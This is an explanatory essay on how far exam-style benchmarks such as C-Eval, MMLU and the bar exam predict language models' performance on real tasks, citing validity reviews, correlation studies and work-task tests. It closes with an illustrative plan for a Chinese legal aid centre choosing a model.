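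If questions have a different order of difficulty for a model than for people, its score is weaker evidence that it has the other abilities of people with that score. The mismatch doesn't show that the model is incompetent, because a model that answers every question correctly has no order of difficulty at all.

In a small experiment in AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the SAT English questions without the passages they refer to. It got 51.0 percent right, and 63.6 percent with solved examples in the prompt, compared with 88.8 percent with the passages. Part of its reading score may therefore reflect general knowledge, clues in the options or memorization of published exam papers. People can probably guess some of these answers too, but AGIEval doesn't report human scores without the passages.

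### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the claim. Half of the Uniform Bar Exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing.

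The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain how it had arrived at this one. Martínez found that a chart from the February exam in Illinois gives about the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below first-time candidates. The percentile drops when GPT-4 is compared with other groups:

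| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figures in the last row are calculated from those above them. Martínez estimates that GPT-4 beat 62 percent of first-time candidates, and that 31 percent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of 100 first-timers, 69 would therefore pass, and GPT-4 would beat 62 − 31 = 31 of those 69, or 45 percent. Martínez's abstract gives 48 percent. The estimates for first-timers assume that scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 287.6 and a spread calculated from New York's pass rate. The researchers who originally tested GPT-4 reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress'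 *Stellar or so-so?*.

Martínez also checked the score itself by repeating the multiple-choice part. The model answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly, almost exactly the original 75.7. But its score rose from about 150 with a bare prompt, at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates, to about 164 with worked examples in the prompt, at the 87th.

The writing score is less certain. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays don't report having trained as bar examiners or used an official marking guide. They compared the essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland, but the marks those answers received aren't public. This uncertainty matters because writing is closer to what lawyers do every day, as Martínez says in NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

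The right comparison group depends on the question. A law school that wants to compare a model with its graduates would use first-time candidates. A client choosing between a model and a lawyer would want the model compared at least with people who passed, and preferably with experienced lawyers, who have no reason to sit the exam again. For a licence, the percentile doesn't matter, and GPT-4's 298 was comfortably above the usual pass mark. AGIEval's human scores need the same care, because its "top" score stands for the best 1 percent of candidates on the SAT but the best 10 percent on the Chinese lawyer qualification test.

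Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, and some may well score in the top 10 percent of any of these groups. That would show that they score as well as competent lawyers, but not that their scores are equally good evidence of competence.

### What scores are good for without the human comparison

Exam scores can be useful even if they don't mean the same for models as for people. A low score still reveals a gap. GPT-4 did far worse than the average candidate on the Chinese lawyer qualification test, which was good evidence that it didn't know enough Chinese law, even if a pass would not have proved competence. Before drawing such a conclusion, the tester has to make sure that the scoring program could read the model's answers. Even then, a product that can search the web may be able to look up what the model doesn't know.

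A broad exam also measures knowledge, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to do. A model that gets 90 percent of C-Eval's questions right without having memorised them must have learned much of what Chinese schools and universities teach. But it may not use that knowledge when it matters. A model can pick the right time limit for a lawsuit from four options and still fail to mention it to a tenant who describes a dispute without asking about deadlines.

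Developers choosing between two versions of a model may need only a ranking. Sühr and colleagues accept this use of benchmarks. They cite a study that recreated the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. But they add that such rankings are stable only when the models have learned from the same data. Meituan's comparison of two internal layouts meets this condition, but a leaderboard of rival companies' models doesn't.

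The mix of subjects can also decide a ranking. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions in MMLU. With a simple average over questions, extra training in law can therefore lift a model above one that is much better at chemistry. C-Eval avoids this problem by averaging over subjects, but its builders still had to choose the subjects.

### The Oxford review of 445 benchmarks

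Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, a review led from the University of Oxford, examined how benchmark builders deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a set of questions about every paper. Some of the results were:

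| What the papers do | Share |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Present evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compare models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8 percent of cases, such as that of "harmlessness". The figure for evidence is based on a loose standard, because it includes papers that only suggest that the benchmark's design reflects what users want. Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

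These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

In 38.2 percent of the benchmarks, at least some of the questions came from human exams or other existing sources. Bean and colleagues give AIME, an American mathematics competition, as an example of the problems this can cause. Candidates may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well it will do with large numbers, which models often get wrong.

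The review makes eight recommendations, and the first is to define exactly what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out. For C-Eval, the definition might be "the ability to answer four-option questions from mainland Chinese school, university and professional syllabuses, without any written work". The others include checking for leaked questions, reporting uncertainty, analysing the models' errors and justifying the test's relevance to real applications. Bean and colleagues turned the recommendations into a checklist and suggest that benchmark builders publish their answers in an appendix and explain any item they skipped.

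## Whether exam scores predict performance on real tasks

Researchers can test whether exam scores predict performance on other work by comparing models' results on both. Exam scores can help a buyer a good deal in choosing between models, but they hardly help in estimating how often a model will get the job right. If one model scores 92 percent in law and another scores 71, the first will probably give better legal advice, but that doesn't mean 92 percent of its advice will be correct.

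### Exams agree with other exams

Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared how 37 benchmarks rank 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Six of the benchmarks were exams: AGIEval, C-Eval, CMMLU, MMLU, GAOKAO-Bench and ARC, a set of American school science questions. Among the five exams other than GAOKAO-Bench, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.7.

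A correlation ρ is easier to interpret as a chance of picking the right model. If scores roughly follow bell curves, the model that does better on one test also does better on the other with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is about 75 percent for a correlation of 0.7. So for two models picked at random, C-Eval and CMMLU should agree on which is better at least three times out of four.

Some of this agreement among exams may come from training on mock papers like those used to build both C-Eval and CMMLU. Benchmarks other than exams were less consistent. Three tests of summarising fell into three separate groups, because models that did well on one often did badly on another. Zan and colleagues advise users to run a new test for each new need, rather than assume that abilities that go together in people also go together in models.

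The format of a test matters too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks, all in English or at least in Latin characters. Knowledge tests and reasoning tests ranked the models similarly. A shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). Tests with free answers marked by another model formed a separate group. A multiple-choice law exam may therefore be a poor predictor of the quality of written legal advice, since the subject is the same but the format isn't.

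### One general ability, or many paid for separately

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

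Statisticians summarise such a pattern with a general factor, a single number per model that explains as much of the variation in scores as possible. This factor explained about half of the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and 75 percent in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used ten benchmarks and 156 models. The share depends on the choice of benchmarks and models.

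Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. One is that a single deep ability improves performance on everything, including tasks nobody had in mind during training. The other is that many separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work on each. If the first explanation is right, a C-Eval score is some evidence about almost any task. If the second is right, it is evidence only about tasks developers have also worked on, which may not include running a help desk for Chinese tenants.

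Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for separate abilities in a weaker second factor, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. Models that score high on this factor are good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. But the factor is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat the question as settled.

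### Why the correlation fades among strong models

A high correlation across all models can be nearly worthless for choosing between two good ones. Suppose that a model's score on any test is its general strength plus something particular to that test. If general strength has a spread (standard deviation) of s points among the models, and the particular part has a spread of e points, the correlation between two tests is

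s² / (s² + e²).

With e set at 5 points, the results are:

| Models compared | Spread of general strength | Correlation | Chance that the exam picks the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong together | 15 points | 0.90 | 86% |
| Only the leaders | 2 points | 0.14 | 54% |

The spreads are invented. The tests are equally good in both rows, but the leading models differ so little in general strength that the particular part decides their order, and the exam is hardly better than a coin toss at predicting which model will do better on real tasks.

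Published correlations mostly resemble the first row. Epoch AI notes that almost any benchmark will rank models released years apart in the same order, and one of the benchmarks it tracks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). Zan and colleagues used only small models so that size would not determine the ranking, but scores on one of the reading tests still ranged from 22.4 to 92.2 percent. They had too few large models to repeat the analysis on them.

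*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) shows the effect in tests of social bias, which could not reliably rank ten leading models. Most of the tests became more consistent after the researchers added six weaker models. The tests had not changed, so the most likely explanation is that the leading models were too similar to rank reliably.

Two models with nearly equal exam scores can also perform differently on real tasks. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of research and development in materials science, two Qwen models score 18.7 points apart. The same models score 94.8 and 94.9 percent on MaScQA, an older, nearly saturated set of exam questions in the same field.

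Two models with equal scores can behave differently, even when those scores are below the maximum. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pairs of models with more than 60 percent accuracy on MMLU-Pro disagreed on 16 to 38 percent of its questions.

Controlling for a model's general strength can show whether an exam adds information. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did this for common-sense tests, using 23 models from six families. They predicted results on eight language tasks from a model's size and its scores on unrelated tests, then checked whether adding the common-sense scores improved predictions for model families not used to fit the formula. The scores consistently improved predictions for only a few tasks, such as judging what a person with a false belief would think, and performance on sarcasm remained hard to predict. Removing or rewording bad questions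 in the common-sense tests did not make them better predictors. Some of the tasks had fewer than 100 questions, so the study could have missed small effects. Nobody seems to have run the same analysis for C-Eval and a set of Chinese office tasks.

### SuperCLUE: the same questions with and without options

The closest Chinese study is from 2023, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SuperCLUE*, asked whether multiple-choice accuracy predicts which model users prefer. They collected three kinds of evidence:

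- **User votes.** On a public website, people put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The team gathered about 9,900 votes and used the share of comparisons that a model won or tied as its measure of real use.
- **Open questions.** The team wrote 300 questions in ten categories that users cared about, from small talk to code, and a follow-up to each. GPT-4 compared every answer with ChatGPT's.
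- **Closed questions.** GPT-3.5 turned the 300 first questions into four-option items, which people then checked and corrected.

The closed questions weren't from exams. That makes the study less direct as a test of C-Eval but better as a test of the format, because the open and closed versions ask about the same thing. These are the results for eight of the 11 models, in percent:

| Model | Closed | Open, first question | Open, follow-up | User votes |
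|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 64.3 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 86.0 |
| MiniMax | 60.7 | 65.3 | 47.3 | 86.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 85.6 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.2 | 51.2 | 30.1 | 82.8 |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 56.7 | 57.1 | 41.7 | not included |
| Ziya-13B | 56.7 | 29.1 | 14.1 | 72.5 |
| MOSS | 41.0 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 69.0 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.7 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 80.2 |

Wenxin Yiyan and Ziya-13B tied on the closed questions, but Wenxin Yiyan did almost twice as well on the open ones. Seven of the eight Chinese models in the study scored between 55 and 61 percent on the closed questions, but between 29 and 65 percent on the open versions. Scores on the two formats had a rank correlation of 0.52 across the eight models, which was not statistically significant.

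Xu and colleagues then compared the results on each kind of question with the user votes. The correlation was 0.80 for closed questions, 0.87 for open first questions and 0.90 for follow-ups. A nearly equal mix of closed questions and follow-ups reached 0.94. They concluded that closed questions alone cannot substitute for user preferences, but that closed and open questions together predict those preferences better than either kind does alone.

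The conclusion is sensible, but these correlations are weak support for it. They can be reproduced from the table only by leaving out Claude-instant and RWKV, which leaves five models. With all seven models that users voted on, the correlation with the votes falls to 0.40 for closed questions and 0.69 for follow-ups. Most of the drop for closed questions comes from RWKV, which scored below the guessing rate on them, probably because it failed to answer with a letter, but did reasonably well in the votes. The team also chose the weights of the mix to fit the same five results, so the mix's correlation of 0.94 was bound to be high.

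Five models are too few for comparing benchmarks. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats advice to use at least ten. It gives a standard error of about 0.27 for the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of 15 items, and the same formula gives 0.5 for five.

SuperCLUE has since moved away from the 2023 design. The April 2024 edition tested 32 models on 2,194 questions, according to *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Four AI models marked the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The team reported very high correlations with Chatbot Arena, a large international voting site, and 93.8 percent reliability in a manual check of 100 questions. A separate edition tests models that can read images. Its December 2025 round had 20 sub-tasks, according to SenseTime, the company whose model ranked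 first in China.

The rankings have become much tighter. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo led the best Chinese models by more than four points. In March 2026, ByteDance's Doubao Seed-2.0-pro scored 71.53, less than a point behind GPT-5.4 in third place, according to the Sina account 天天值得买 (2026), in *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板*. With gaps this small, it is as hard to tell strong models apart with SuperCLUE as with any exam.

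User votes can also be a much poorer guide to performance on a specific job than a test that closely resembles it. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast what happens when a company changes something, and compares the results with forecasts of real changes. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, though the plausible range runs down to 0.50. Its ranking correctly identified the better forecaster in 89 percent of pairs, compared with 67 percent for the models' prices and 60 percent for a general leaderboard of user votes.

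### When a person has to use the answer

The evidence on ranking does not show how well a high-scoring model will perform real tasks. The clearest warning comes from a randomised study of medical advice, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Each participant had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

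| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Many left out important symptoms, and the models offered wrong suggestions along with right ones, so users had to choose between them. In one scenario, two people described a brain haemorrhage in similar words and received opposite advice.

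The multiple-choice format can't be the main reason for this gap, since the models working alone also did well when they answered the scenarios in their own words. Results got worse when people without medical training had to decide what to tell the model and what to believe. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully or less carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's models. But to show that a newer model has closed the gap, a developer would need another study with people, because a model could score higher on exams and still fail in the same way.

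### Office tasks and freelance projects

Researchers have also tested models on samples of paid work. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's work at least as good as the expert's.

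The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects, such as a video animation, an architectural plan or a small game. Freelancers took an average of almost 29 hours per project. An AI system succeeds on a project only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

GPT-5 took both tests in autumn 2025, a few weeks after it had scored 87.9 on LLMEval-Fair's private exam questions:

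| Test | What the score means | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMEval-Fair | Share of marks on university questions | 87.9 |
| GDPval | Work at least as good as an expert's | 38.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 1.7% |

These percentages measure different things, so the gaps between them don't measure lost ability. For example, an average human expert would score about 50 percent in GDPval's comparisons, even with excellent work. Still, nobody could have predicted the two lower figures from the highest one.

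Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. When the benchmark was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4. When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six of the 240. That result is more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since, so it doesn't show what they can do now.

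Differences between the two tests help explain why the same model did much better on one of them. A GDPval task comes with its instructions and files and requires one well-defined document. Many freelance projects require several kinds of files that have to work together, and one broken file can make the whole delivery fail.

Testing firms have also shifted towards work tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. The firm's main index has separate sections for office work and coding, though it keeps a set of hard academic questions.

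### Forty-nine of 50 problems, and 49.1 percent

Chandra and colleagues (*TheoPhysEval*, late 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 of the final answers right. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Several of the model's answers looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions.

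The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in the same month. It grades a model's changes to a software project by whether the project's maintainer would accept them into the code. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1 percent, in the company's own comparison.

Neither test is a multiple-choice exam, so something else must explain the contrast, possibly how much each task leaves unstated. The physics problems are well defined and contain the information the solver needs, but a change to a program has to fit code that other people wrote, including conventions they may never have written down.

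The criteria for success also differ. A physics answer counts as correct if the final result is correct, even if the derivation is clumsy, but a maintainer can reject a working code change because it is hard to read, lacks tests or will cause problems later. If a journal editor had judged GPT-6 Astra's calculations as papers, fewer than 49 might have passed.

The two figures don't show that physics is easier for AI than programming, because they come from different models and test builders choose how hard to make their tasks. A benchmark on which every model scored 98 percent would be of little use to Cognition, which had already replaced an earlier version of FrontierCode. Fifty problems is also a small sample, so a model that got 49 right could have a true success rate of about 90 percent.

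Legal advice involves both questions with definite answers and work that requires judgment. Whether the deadline for a claim has passed usually has a definite answer, like a calculation. The quality of a letter to a landlord depends on the client, the landlord and what the client wants, so a lawyer has to judge it much as a software maintainer judges a code change.

### Choosing a model for a legal help desk

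Suppose a legal aid centre in Chengdu is choosing among three models to answer tenants and employees who write in. C-Eval has two law subjects, one from college courses and one from the lawyers' qualification exam, with roughly 400 test questions between them. The models score 92, 90 and 71 percent on these questions (all the numbers in this example are invented).

The scores are enough to drop model C, which is 19 points behind B, or about seven standard errors, once the centre has checked that the scoring program could read C's answers. The gap between A and B is only one standard error. Even if a two-point lead on the exam were certain, it would be a weak reason to expect better advice, because both models are strong.

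A law score may also be a weaker measure of legal knowledge than it seems. Zan and colleagues found that models' rankings in the subject groups of C-Eval and CMMLU closely followed their overall rankings. The questions also date from 2023 or earlier. China began to raise its retirement age in January 2025, so a model could lose marks for answering according to current pension law.

C-Eval also can't measure whether a model asks the right questions. A woman might write, "My boss never paid my overtime. Can I still get it?" Under Chinese law, the usual one-year limit for taking a claim for unpaid wages to arbitration doesn't apply while she still has the job. Once the job ends, she has one year from that date, so if she left 11 months ago, she has only a few weeks left. An exam question would state the date, but she leaves it out because she doesn't know it matters, so a good adviser has to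 ask.

So the centre needs a trial, and it should test the whole service with people in it:

1. Staff take 200 recent cases from the archive, remove the names, and write down the facts of each. They keep the client's first message as it was, spelling mistakes included.
2. Volunteers play the clients. They know the facts but reveal only what a client would mention or what the adviser asks for.
3. Three volunteers play each case, one with the centre's present service, one with model A and one with model B. The centre assigns them at random.
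4. Two lawyers read what each client finally understood and planned to do, without knowing where the advice came from. They decide whether they would let it stand, and record serious errors, such as a missed deadline or an invented law, separately.

This means 600 conversations and 1,200 verdicts. At ten minutes per verdict, the lawyers would need 200 hours. AI markers could take over part of the work. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of magistrate-level legal tasks, four AI markers ranked the models almost identically. But AI markers can all miss the same errors, so the lawyers should still mark a good sample and all the cases with deadlines.

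The results might be:

| | Present service | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice the lawyers would let stand | 65% | 61% | 74% |
| Cases with a serious error | 8 | 14 | 5 |

Model B did better with clients despite its lower exam score. If A and B received different verdicts in 50 cases, and B did better in 38 of those, its lead is (38 − 12) / √50, or 3.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to luck. The lawyers' notes should show where A went wrong. If A mostly failed to ask about dates, instructing it to ask might fix the problem, and the centre could test that on new cases.

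The centre should decide beforehand how it will act on each result, so that a favourite doesn't get special treatment. South Korea's government does something similar when it selects national AI models. According to 서 (2026), *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, its second round gives 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgement and 25 to users. For a help desk, the trial should count for more than that, and no exam score should make up for serious errors.

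Five serious errors in 200 cases is too little evidence to prove that Model B is safer than the present service. The true rate of serious errors could be from about 1 to 6 percent, or 100 to 600 people if the centre serves 10,000 clients a year. The centre could reasonably choose B to draft the answers and have a lawyer read any answer involving a deadline before sending it.
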